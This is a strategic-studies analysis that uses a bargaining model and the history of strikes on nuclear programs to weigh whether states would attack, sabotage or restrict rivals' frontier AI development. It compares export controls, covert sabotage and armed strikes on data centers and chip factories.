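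In the model, low distinguishability reduces p, and high integration makes p harder to raise because states resist the necessary inspections. Integration also affects C, the cost of prevention.

### When an attacker would destroy its own gains

The two-period game leaves out any benefits the preventing state gets from its rival's civilian AI. Suppose these are worth 0.2 and an attack would end them. C then rises from 0.2 to 0.4, which is more than the 0.36 the preventing state would lose if its rival gained the new capability. The payoff from attacking falls from 1.13 to 0.93, while the payoff from waiting stays at 0.97, so the preventing state holds back.

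The shared benefits must be worth at least 0.16 to have this effect. If an attack would cut them off in both periods, 0.085 per period is enough.

Benefits just below this level make war slightly more likely, just as any increase in C does while C is below 0.36. If p is 0.5, shared benefits of 0.15 raise the chance of war from 0.82 to 0.86, while benefits of 0.17 reduce it to zero. A government that expands trade to prevent a war may therefore see no improvement until trade is large enough to remove the reason to attack.

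Only the attacker's own losses count in this calculation. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* (2026) calls this the first deliberate wartime attack on commercial data centers. The strikes caused outages at banks (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, *In the Line of Fire*, 2026), but Iran's own economy depended little on those services. Iran was striking back in a war, not trying to stop an AI program, but the damage to other people's commerce did not deter it and may have been part of the purpose.

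### How much AI the United States and China share

Direct trade in AI between the United States and China is fairly small, and both governments have been willing to reduce it. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, sold about $17 billion of products to China, including Hong Kong, in the year to January 2025, or about 13 percent of its revenue. In April 2025 Washington restricted sales of the H20, the best AI chip that Nvidia could still sell there, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge. Washington allowed sales again that summer, but Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Since both governments have given up some of this trade in peacetime, neither is likely to call off an attack to save it.

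There is even less trade in American models, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. Chinese models are more popular in the United States than American models are in China. Many are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run their trained parameters. In 2025, Airbnb said that its customer service relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. But if someone destroyed Alibaba's data centers, Airbnb's copy would still work, and Airbnb would lose only future versions.

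China may have more to lose from an attack on American data centers. Chinese companies such as Zhongji Innolight supply many of the optical modules that carry data between chips in those data centers. China could also benefit from American AI without buying it, for instance if an American model helped discover a drug that later became available in Chinese hospitals. Such benefits might become very large, but a leader deciding whether to attack would struggle to estimate them and could easily ignore them.

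Ordinary trade probably protects AI companies more than AI trade does. The two countries exchanged about $580 billion worth of goods in 2024. An open attack on a data center could put all of that trade at risk, while secret sabotage might endanger much less of it.

None of these figures converts neatly into a share of the total value in dispute. But if shared benefits were 0.16, the preventing state would lose about a sixth of that value by attacking, in addition to the costs of fighting. AI trade between the United States and China does not currently look nearly that valuable, so civilian value adds less to C than the size of the AI industry might suggest.

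### The price of giving AI up

Civilian value also raises the payment needed to persuade a rival to stop. Suppose the preventing state can pay the investing state to stop, and both would keep their word. In the baseline, the investing state would give up a gain of 0.36 by stopping but save the 0.05 it would have spent, for a net loss of 0.31. The preventing state would avoid a loss of 0.36. Any payment between 0.31 and 0.36 therefore leaves both better off than if the program went ahead without an attack.

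If the program would also bring the investing state's own economy benefits with a present value of 0.1, that state will want at least 0.41 to stop, which is more than its rival will offer. No deal is acceptable to both states once these benefits exceed 0.05. The benefits include more than the revenue that makes companies hard to deter, because customers who use AI also gain from it.

Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this problem by letting countries give up nuclear weapons but keep civilian nuclear power. A similar bargain over AI would let countries keep their civilian models. A rival would need a way to confirm that the models were civilian, and would also have to accept the power the other country might gain from civilian AI.

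Nuclear electricity never made a country rich enough to dominate its neighbors. AI might do so by greatly increasing productivity, because a richer country can afford a larger army and more weapons research. If civilian use alone would raise the investing state's war payoff by 0.25, of the 0.4 the whole program would bring, preventing this would be worth 0.225, more than the baseline C of 0.2. The preventing state would therefore attack a program it knew to be entirely peaceful.

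Economic growth usually takes longer than one period to produce military strength. If the same 0.25 arrived two periods later, it would be worth only 0.18 today, and the rival would wait. Fearon's argument that nuclear weapons limit what a rich country can take from a poorer one also suggests a smaller gain. Still, even a purely civilian AI program could frighten a rival, a situation with no equivalent in nuclear weapons programs, which are military by definition.

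### A visible building with an unknown purpose

Anyone with access to satellite images can find a large data center, because it needs substations and cooling equipment, and its owner usually announces it to investors. Outsiders can estimate its power supply and therefore roughly how many chips it holds. But the owner could use the same building to train a model for customer service or one for cyberattacks, and a single training run might produce a model that is good at both.

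If a state considering a preventive attack can see a facility but can't tell what it is for, it has to guess. In the baseline, it attacks if it thinks the chance of military work is above 56 percent, so a small change in an intelligence estimate can change its decision. At 55 percent it does nothing, and more than half of the programs it tolerates are military. At 57 percent it attacks, and 43 percent of its attacks hit a civilian program.

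The investing state can also choose whether to add military work, knowing that its rival will have to guess whether it has. Vaynman and Volpe warn that open commercial development could serve as cover for such work. The original game describes this situation if "investing" means adding secret military work to a public data center, and p is the chance that the rival recognizes it. p is zero if the rival has perfect photographs of the building but no information about what happens inside.

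In the table below, the civilian program does not affect the balance of power, the military work costs 0.05 and brings the usual gain of 0.4, and p is zero.

| Shared value that an attack destroys | C | Chance that the program hides military work | Chance of attack | Share of attacks that hit a purely civilian program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
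| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | none |

If the two states share none of the civilian value, the rival usually attacks, and nearly half of its attacks mistakenly hit purely civilian programs. Sharing a little makes these mistakes rarer, but only because more of the programs are military. When they share 0.2 (the last row), the rival never attacks and the investing state always adds the military work, so civilian value keeps the peace by protecting a military program.

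Better intelligence about the building would not change any of these figures. A higher chance of recognizing the military work, p, would help, but p may have to be very high. In the baseline, it has to reach about 0.86 to deter the investing state. If civilian customers have already paid for the chips, the military work might cost only 0.01 instead of 0.05, and p would have to reach about 0.97.

### Whether military AI could be made recognizable

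Vaynman and Volpe think governments cannot negotiate limits on AI as a whole, but could keep AI weapons recognizably different from civilian products. In their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, they propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would set rules for military systems. These systems might, for example, carry cryptographic watermarks, run on special chips or stay on isolated networks. Members would sell military AI only to countries that followed the rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of nuclear exporters, requires safeguards from its customers.

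They expect companies to join because staying out could be expensive. The American chemical industry accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year. Governments are also large AI customers and could require the marks in their contracts.

Such rules might well be enforceable on companies that want to obey them. They would do much less about a state that wants to hide military work, because it could leave off the watermark and its system would then look more innocent than it would without the rules. To rule this out, inspectors would have to examine unmarked systems, which would run into the same secrecy problem as before.

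The history of rockets suggests that rules for separating military from civilian use have the best chance when they rely on features armed forces already want. The Soviet Union put missiles in silos to protect them from attack, which also made them easy to recognize. Armed forces already want isolated networks for secret work, but watermarks give them no comparable advantage. Even if a rival identifies an isolated military network, it still can't see what runs on it, and the same model may also be running on a public cloud.

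When Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, the United States already required cloud companies to keep government and military data in the country or on its bases unless they had special authorization. Legal researchers cited by Asia Times (2026) did not know of any authorization for the Gulf data centers. Iran's Revolutionary Guard nevertheless claimed that the buildings supported enemy military and intelligence work, and The Intercept (2026) could not establish whether they did. Iran either did not believe the rule had kept military work out or did not care, and in either case a rule that outsiders cannot check offers little protection.

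Nuclear inspectors can check many things by measuring them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors used a neutron detector to tell the two apart. They see no equivalent for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what a model can do from its internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts on both sides would have to accept.

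Even if every AI weapon, such as a drone or a missile, were perfectly labeled as military, a rival still would not know what the next general-purpose model could do for an army, which is what a state considering a preventive attack most wants to know.

Vaynman and Volpe say their proposal could work only if cheating brings a small advantage and can't be kept secret for long, and if being first to AGI wouldn't let a state eliminate its rivals. In the model, these conditions amount to a small Δ. If δΔ is below 0.2, nobody in the baseline would attack even without the cartel, but it could still save money on arms and prevent some misunderstandings. If the gain is 0.36, a state has much more to win by hiding its work, and the agreement is most likely to fail when a rival has reason to attack.

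## Many developers and the difficulty of stopping them all

Only a few countries have ever been trying to build a first nuclear weapon at any one time. In 2003, for example, Iran, Libya, North Korea and probably Syria were working on weapons or on the material for them. Each country had a single program for an attacker to destroy, whereas frontier AI has many developers, and any that an attacker misses can carry on.

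### Who is at or near the frontier

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from France, Canada, Britain and Hong Kong. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Many of these models were nowhere near the frontier, because a model can count as notable if other researchers cite it often.

Epoch AI's capability index allows a stricter count. In late May 2026 the highest score was 159, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. At least seven developers had models within ten points of that score, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the recent rate. Four were American (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta) and three were Chinese (Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai). Older models from xAI and DeepSeek fell a few points short of that range. The list is probably getting longer. When CAISI, the US government's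 AI testing center, examined a Moonshot model in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at their country's frontier.

### How far behind the followers are

Every model that led Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Epoch found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

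Most estimates for 2026 put Chinese models four to eight months behind the frontier. In April, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Z.ai's June model was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the lag of open-weight models is a similar measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an overall lag of four months in May and a lag in cyber capabilities of six to seven months in October. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured a lag in cyber capabilities of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten in its earlier tests.

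That month, Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to close the gap by beating Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a popular chatbot ranking, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it much worse at hacking than the newest frontier models, and Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed it was about six months behind overall.

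The choice of test explains part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open models trail by four to six months on the public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the private ones, which developers cannot study in advance.

The newest reports give mixed evidence on how far Chinese models lag American ones. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), Moonshot's latest model took 93 days to reach the level of one American model, but it trails the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the Chinese lag may grow to as much as nine months, which would still be a short time in which to profit from a war.

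### How long an attack has to last

In the two-period game, the investing state has no third period in which to try again. In Debs and Monteiro's version without a fixed end, an attack ruins the current investment and prevents a new one for the next N periods, where N is the duration of prevention. The investing state can then start over, so the attack delays its new capability by N + 1 periods.

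In each of those periods, the preventing state keeps an amount Δ that it would otherwise have had to concede. Its total savings, in today's value, are δΔ + δ²Δ and so on, up to δ^(N+1)Δ. An attack pays only if this sum is larger than C. Rearranging the terms gives Debs and Monteiro's condition, under which an attack does not pay if

δΔ ≤ C(1−δ) / (1−δ^(N+1)).

The right-hand side spreads the cost of one attack evenly over the periods in which it keeps the program stopped, as a mortgage spreads the price of a house. The same test therefore applies whether a state attacks once or attacks again each time the program revives.

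With the baseline numbers, attacking is worthwhile however short the delay, because the attacker avoids a loss of 0.36 in the first period alone and loses 0.2 by attacking. The length of the delay matters when the stakes are smaller and the attacker loses more by attacking, as is probably the case between nuclear powers. Suppose Δ is 0.2, C is 0.5 and δ is still 0.9.

| Duration of prevention, N | Value of the delay | Net gain from attacking |
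|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | −0.32 |
| 1 | 0.34 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 0.74 |

The attack is worthwhile only if N, the number of years the program would take to recover, is at least three. If the investment costs 0.05 and the preventing state has an even chance of detecting it, the probability of war in any period when the investing state could build is zero at N = 2, about 96 percent at N = 3, and about 95 percent at N = 10. If two governments' estimates of N differed by a single year, one could therefore expect peace while the other prepared for war.

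The duration stops mattering if detection is almost certain. The investing state then expects an attack each time it tries, so it does not try, and the preventing state never has to attack a second time. With these numbers, the probability of detection, p, would have to be at least 97 percent. Few governments could count on that, because it is hard to tell what a data center is doing.

Attacks on nuclear programs have had very different results. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more money and people into a secret effort to enrich uranium. Historians still argue about whether that attack delayed an Iraqi bomb.

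### Several targets

An attacker facing several developers may have to stop every one of them. If each attack has a 90 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the attacker has a 59 percent chance of stopping all of them when there are five developers and a 35 percent chance when there are ten. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all ten, the attacker would need about a 99 percent chance of success against each.

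If any developer that survives an attack could bring about the whole power shift, stopping most of them is worth nothing. A rival must then multiply the value of the delay by the chance of stopping them all, so an attack must cause a longer delay to be worthwhile.

| Developers | Chance of stopping them all | Shortest N at which an attack pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 6 |
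| 10 | 0.35 | 15 |

The table keeps C at 0.5, which favors the attacker, because hitting ten companies would destroy more than hitting one.

The attacks may not be independent, though. A cyber weapon that works on one company's data centers may work on all those with the same chips and software, which would raise the chance of complete success back toward 0.9. But the first attack would warn the other companies, which could then disconnect their systems or move their work. A state that had planned ten surprise attacks might manage only two or three.

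### What helps a program recover

A country recovers fastest from the loss of its leading developer when another is close behind. As Amodei observed when Anthropic paused, the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If one period lasts a year and a second American company would reach the same capability six months after the first, destroying the leader spares a rival only half of the first year's loss of 0.18, or about 0.09. Any plausible attack on the United States would do the rival more harm than that.

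Copied model weights are harder to destroy than companies. Klyman and Piliero point out that moving reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across a border is fairly easy to notice, while little can stop an AI model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. DW reports that Chinese companies have produced dozens of open models. CAISI downloaded one model, GLM-5.2, and tested it on its own cloud servers. CAISI's copy, like Airbnb's copy of Qwen, would survive an attack on the developer's data centers.

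However, a preventive attack is meant to stop the next model, which nobody has released yet. Copies of older models only give the surviving developers a better starting point, and how much that helps depends on the cost of training a successor.

The computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 that GPT-5 had scored five months earlier. By Epoch's estimates, which are rough for GPT-5, Kimi took less than a tenth as much computation to train. About 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed could do that training in 100 days. An attacker would struggle to ensure that a large country had fewer than 1,700 chips left.

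Moonshot needed methods as well as chips, and it could draw on those that other developers had published, such as the ones DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. Bombing a data center would leave the published methods available, and researchers who had read about them could go to work for another developer.

### Why recovery could still be slow

These figures show how fast followers can catch up while somebody else is leading, and may be a poor guide to how fast they would advance if the leader were gone. Followers know which approaches work because the leader has already tried them. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. If much of the followers' progress comes from copying, destroying the leader would slow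 them too, and N would be longer than the usual gap of four to eight months.

The supply of chips is a more serious weakness. According to Stanford HAI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia chips provide more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, compares AI chips to uranium because a state that controls the supply can limit what everyone else builds.

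A chip factory takes years to build and equip, so an attack on one could well meet the three-year test that an attack on a single AI company fails. But existing chips would keep working, and Stanford HAI puts the world's stock at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, training xAI's Grok 4 took almost 90 times as much computation as training Kimi K2.5. About 145,000 H100s, less than 1 percent of the stock, could still train Grok 4 in 100 days. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, and future models will need far more computation than Grok 4 did. Losing TSMC would therefore stop the growth in computing power that developers rely on, but they could keep training models at roughly today's scale.

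Attacking TSMC would also hurt the attacker. American companies depend on TSMC more than anyone, so the United States would wreck its own industry. China has less to lose, because Huawei supplies a small but growing share of AI chips, but an attack on Taiwan could start a war far more destructive than the one represented by a C of 0.5 in the example. Export controls can restrict the same supply without force, and they affect every developer in the target country.

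The largest data centers are another concentrated target. They take a long time to build, and only a few companies own sites big enough for the largest training runs. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that rivals can probably see and sabotage frontier projects at present, because training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. They also list as an open research question how long a country would need to make its own chips, build a data center or reach a given level of AI. A government choosing between N = 2 and N = 3 would need those estimates before attacking.

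### If only the leader matters

An attacker might not need to stop every developer. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The threat applies only to a project about to pull decisively ahead, so an attacker can ignore companies that merely keep up with the rest. On this view, counting seven developers overstates how many an attacker would have to stop, since only one or two could be close to a decisive breakthrough at any moment.

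Attacking the leading AI developer works best if it is well ahead of everyone else in its own country. Suppose China fears an American company that is nine months ahead of any Chinese one, and the next American company is eight months ahead. Destroying the leader would gain China one month. If the leader's AI had begun to speed up its own research and the runner-up's had not, the same attack might gain China several years, and China would have only one target to hit.

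The case for attacking only the leader depends on a breakthrough that others cannot quickly repeat. The attacker would also have to identify the leader. Companies keep their newest models private for a time, so the company with the best public model may not have the best model overall.

Barnett and Scher note that mutual threats of sabotage also require developers to keep their work safe from terrorists and other private groups while leaving it exposed enough for foreign governments to watch and damage. If a leader's security is too weak, several others may already have copies of what an attacker means to destroy.

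### Who pays for an attack that helps everyone

When several states fear the same program, each would prefer that another state attack it. The attacker uses its own resources and faces the retaliation, while the others benefit from the same delay without doing either.

Suppose an attack on an American project would cost 0.5 and be worth 0.3 each to China and Russia. Neither would attack alone, even though their combined gain of 0.6 would exceed the cost. They could share the cost, but each would have an incentive to promise help and then withhold it.

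A state that would gain from attacking alone may still wait if another state might attack instead. With N = 3, the delay is worth 0.62 to each threatened state, so a single threatened state would attack and gain 0.12 overall. If there are two, each would rather let the other attack and gain the full 0.62. If they cannot coordinate, each attacks with a probability of about 0.19, which makes attacking and waiting equally good for the other. The chance that at least one attacks is then 35 percent. With three threatened states it falls to 27 percent, so the project becomes slightly safer when it threatens more states.

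These probabilities assume that the states are equally worried and that nobody knows who will move first. In practice, the most frightened state may have to act because the others expect it to and hold back. Israel bombed Osirak in 1981, and the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it. Presumably few Council members wanted Saddam Hussein to have a bomb, but they could leave the risk to Israel and criticize it afterward.

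Attackers also have to consider who would benefit from the damage. If the United States and China wrecked each other's data centers, companies in South Korea or France would be much closer to the frontier, and they could start from the best open-weight models that either country had released. In the example with N = 3, a state that expected to lose more than 0.12 to such bystanders would not attack. This fear is weaker than it might be, because no other country had a developer among the seven near the frontier in May 2026. It would grow if more countries caught up.

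### Whether many developers calm a rival or alarm it

Competition could reduce the incentive to attack by stopping anyone from getting far ahead. Suppose the preventing state's own companies would match a new capability some years after the investing state had it. The preventing state would then make concessions only until its companies caught up, so even a perfect attack could spare it only those concessions. With Δ at 0.2 and C at 0.5, an attack is not worthwhile if the preventing state expects to catch up within three years. Chinese developers trail by less than one year on nearly every current estimate, which gives China a strong reason to wait.

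This argument is weaker if a brief lead lets the investing state take something it can keep after the lead ends. It is also weaker if progress speeds up, because a six-month lead would then mean a larger difference in capability. Mowshowitz makes this point about Kimi K3, which is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models were, though "the months are denser now."

The alarming argument is that nobody can promise restraint for all the developers. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would have to cover at least seven companies and any newcomers. If it applied to every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, inspectors would have more models to check each year. Epoch AI projects that many models will exceed any such threshold, and concludes that regulators would have to handle them all or keep raising the threshold.

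But a broken promise leads to a preventive attack only if the attack would work. The companies that make an American promise hard to believe also make the program hard to stop. In the model, this difficulty matters more than distrust, because once N is too short to justify C, the preventing state tolerates the program whether or not it trusts its rival.

A rival may fear several developers more than it would fear a single laboratory. Suppose four American companies each have an independent 5 percent chance per year of a decisive breakthrough. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 19 percent, and destroying one company lowers it only to about 14 percent. A rival that wants American AI as a whole to slow down therefore has little reason to bomb any one company. It would gain more from a measure that affects all four, such as cutting off their supply of chips.

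## Export controls, sabotage and armed attack compared

When two rivals both have nuclear weapons and several AI developers, an armed attack usually harms the attacker more than the delay helps it. A government that rules out bombing may still want to slow its rival, and it can block chip exports or secretly sabotage a training run. The history of nuclear programs gives some evidence of how often governments use force and how much time they gain by it.

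### The record of attacks on nuclear programs

After Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, the political scientists Fuhrmann and Kreps began to catalog every strike on a nuclear facility since 1941, and looked for cases in which a state seriously considered a strike but held back. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) reports that most attacks happened during wars that were already under way, such as the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway and Iraq's bombing of the unfinished Iranian power plant at Bushehr. Only two of the 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 came in peacetime, both by Israel.

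Many other plans were never carried out. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union unsuccessfully asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant. The Kennedy administration considered sending Taiwanese saboteurs into China, and even using tactical nuclear weapons, to stop the Chinese bomb.

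*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) found that, in cases up to 2000, states were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, a country's nuclear program if they had fought that country before, if it was highly autocratic, or if its foreign policy interests differed from their own. Fox and colleagues later reran the analysis and got the same figure for the effect of past conflict, which confirms the calculation but not the explanation.

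Neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of condemnation seemed to deter states in this study. But Indian officials did worry about condemnation, and George W. Bush declined to order a US strike on the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback". The study counts plans as well as attacks, so perhaps such worries stop some attacks at the last moment but seldom keep a frightened government from planning one.

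The study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so it offers little evidence of how the risk of retaliation would affect decisions in Washington or Beijing. The Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, five years after the first Chinese test, but did not. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, but this was during a war, and the missiles missed.

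Governments trying to slow a bomb program have used secret violence far more often than the famous air raids suggest. An analysis in Lawfare finds 70 attacks on nuclear programs since 1942, and killing people was the most common method, ahead of airstrikes and sabotage. Covert operations have also become more frequent.

### How much time the attacks gained

Iraq's Osiraq reactor, which France had supplied and international inspectors visited, was a single target. Israel destroyed it in 1981, and France refused to help Iraq's nuclear program afterward. But Iraq expanded its secret weapons effort from roughly 400 scientists to about 7,000. According to the Belfer Center, Iraq was on the verge of a nuclear weapons capability when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the program. The raid delayed a plutonium bomb from Osiraq, if Iraq could have made one there under inspection, but it may have sped up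 Iraq's progress toward another kind of nuclear bomb.

Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, before it was running. This attack looks like the clearest success, because the Syrians bulldozed the ruins and never rebuilt. But Syria also depended on North Korean help and fell into civil war four years later, so it is hard to know how long the bombing alone would have delayed the program.

Sabotage has a less certain record. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, broke about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. American officials reportedly thought it had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years, but skeptics pointed out that Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising.

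The estimates for Iran in 2025 differ even more. Israel attacked on June 13 and killed nuclear scientists, and the United States bombed three sites nine days later. In a leaked early assessment, American military intelligence put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, but the Pentagon soon claimed one to two years. Eight months after the first campaign, Israel and the United States attacked again, starting a war that lasted until Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal in June 2026, as Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026) reports.

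In October 2026 the head of the IAEA said there was no evidence that Iran had repaired the bombed sites, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). That is a delay of at least 16 months at those sites. But Iran may still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing, experts warned in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). With that uranium and a hidden plant, Iran could be much closer to a bomb than it would seem from the damage to the bombed sites.

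The attacks on Iran also went against a sensible forecast. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack was less likely than the press suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly and partly because Iran had spread out its facilities. The first reason no longer held after the two countries exchanged missile strikes in 2024. Iran's facilities were still spread out, but Israel attacked anyway. Spreading out facilities can make an attack less effective, but it may not deter a frightened enemy.

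The Soufan Center (2025) warned that the American strikes could become a precedent for other nuclear-armed powers. The Loop's *How can we protect nuclear facilities?* notes that Israel's military called its attack preemptive, although Netanyahu seemed to appeal to preventive self-defense, which has a much weaker legal basis.

### What a government could do about a rival's AI

The methods that governments used against nuclear programs have rough equivalents for AI. The judgments in this table are only approximate.

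| Method | Cost to the preventing state | Likely delay | Can the target tell who did it? | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Lost sales and trade retaliation | Months, while the controls last | Yes | Low |
| Covert sabotage or cyberattack | Small, unless exposed | Weeks or months | Often not | Moderate |
| Killing researchers | Small, unless exposed | Short, since others know the work | Sometimes | High |
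| Missile strikes on data centers | Retaliation, perhaps war | Months to a few years | Yes | Very high |
| Destroying chip factories | War, and a shortage of chips at home | Years | Yes | Very high |

The example from the discussion of many developers can show why mild methods may be worthwhile when violent ones are not. In that example, the gain Δ is 0.2, a year's delay is worth 0.18, and an armed attack costs 0.5. Suppose export controls cost the preventing state 0.03 in lost sales for each new capability they delay. Suppose sabotage costs 0.01 to carry out and, if exposed, leads to a conflict that costs another 0.5.

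| Method | Delay | Value of the delay | Expected cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | 6 months | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Sabotage with a 2 percent chance of exposure | 3 months | 0.045 | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| Sabotage with a 10 percent chance of exposure | 3 months | 0.045 | 0.06 | −0.015 |
| Armed attack | 1 year | 0.18 | 0.5 | −0.32 |

The costs and delays are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact values. The case for an expensive attack is weaker because AI advances in small steps, rivals trade with each other, and many developers are doing the work. These factors weaken the case for a cheap measure much less, since it only has to gain a few months. Rivals should therefore make many attempts to hold back frontier AI, mostly by means other than armed attack.

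That conclusion holds only if the expected power shift is moderate. If leaders believed that a rival's AI would defeat their nuclear forces, Δ might be 0.65, and a year's delay would be worth 0.585. A delay of a little over ten months would then offset a loss of 0.5 from an armed attack.

### Chip controls since 2022

The United States has been trying for four years to hold back Chinese AI with export controls. In October 2022 the Commerce Department stopped American companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed slower chips just under the limits. The department banned those a year later, and Nvidia designed the H20 to meet the new limits. In December 2024 the department extended the controls to the fast memory that AI chips need.

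The Trump administration has loosened the controls. In 2025 it let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, then agreed that the government would take 15 percent of the revenue. That December, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, with the government taking 25 percent. A January 2026 rule let officials approve such sales case by case and capped their volume, but kept Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips off limits.

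It is hard to tell how much time the controls have gained. Chinese developers lag by four to eight months, but if they could have bought all the chips they wanted, they might still have trailed or might have taken the lead.

Computing power gives another rough estimate of China's lag. A 2025 Epoch AI survey of large AI computing clusters found that the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance and China about 15 percent, a fivefold difference. Epoch has also estimated that the computation used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year, so China would be about a year behind if computing power were all that mattered. The actual gap is smaller, probably because Chinese companies have made up for part of the shortage with more efficient methods and what they learn from American models.

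DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never a lack of money. This is good evidence that the export controls hurt, since he had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective. However, DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on about 2,000 slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China and that the first version of the controls allowed.

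Smuggling weakens the controls further. The Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, most likely about 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they could train a model like Grok 4 in about 100 days. The controls therefore can't keep a determined Chinese company from training one large model, but they make it harder for ten companies to run thousands of experiments and serve millions of customers at once, which probably slows Chinese AI as a whole.

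Export controls are also reversible. A government can tighten them a little or offer to lift them as part of a bargain, but it can't undo the bombing of a data center. China has responded by restricting its own exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths, which American manufacturers need. This retaliation has been costly, but neither side has used military force.

Over time, export controls could make violence more likely. They lower C by reducing the AI trade that an attack would destroy. They also make it harder for China to catch up, and the hope of catching up is one of its best reasons to tolerate an American lead.

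### Companies that want to sell

Much of the cost of chip controls falls on a few companies, which can lobby against them. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said they had cut his company's share of the Chinese market from 95 percent to about 50 percent. He argues that the ban gives Huawei a protected market and that the United States would be better off if Chinese developers depended on American chips. Huang met Trump in July 2025, shortly before Nvidia announced the H20 sales would resume.

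Nvidia also opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers offer their best products to American buyers before selling them to China. Congress left it out of the annual defense bill that December.

Huang's argument deserves some weight, though he would profit from the policy he recommends. If Chinese companies depend on American chips, Washington can cut off their supply later, and a ban does encourage them to build replacements. But China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry before 2022, and would probably have continued whatever Nvidia sold. Meanwhile, every chip Nvidia sells to China adds to the computing power that the controls are supposed to limit.

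The companies that sold parts to nuclear programs had no comparable influence. The US government also takes a share of chip revenue, so it now earns money when the controls are loose. A foreign government trying to predict whether the controls will last has to follow American lobbying as well as American strategy.

### Attacks that are hard to trace

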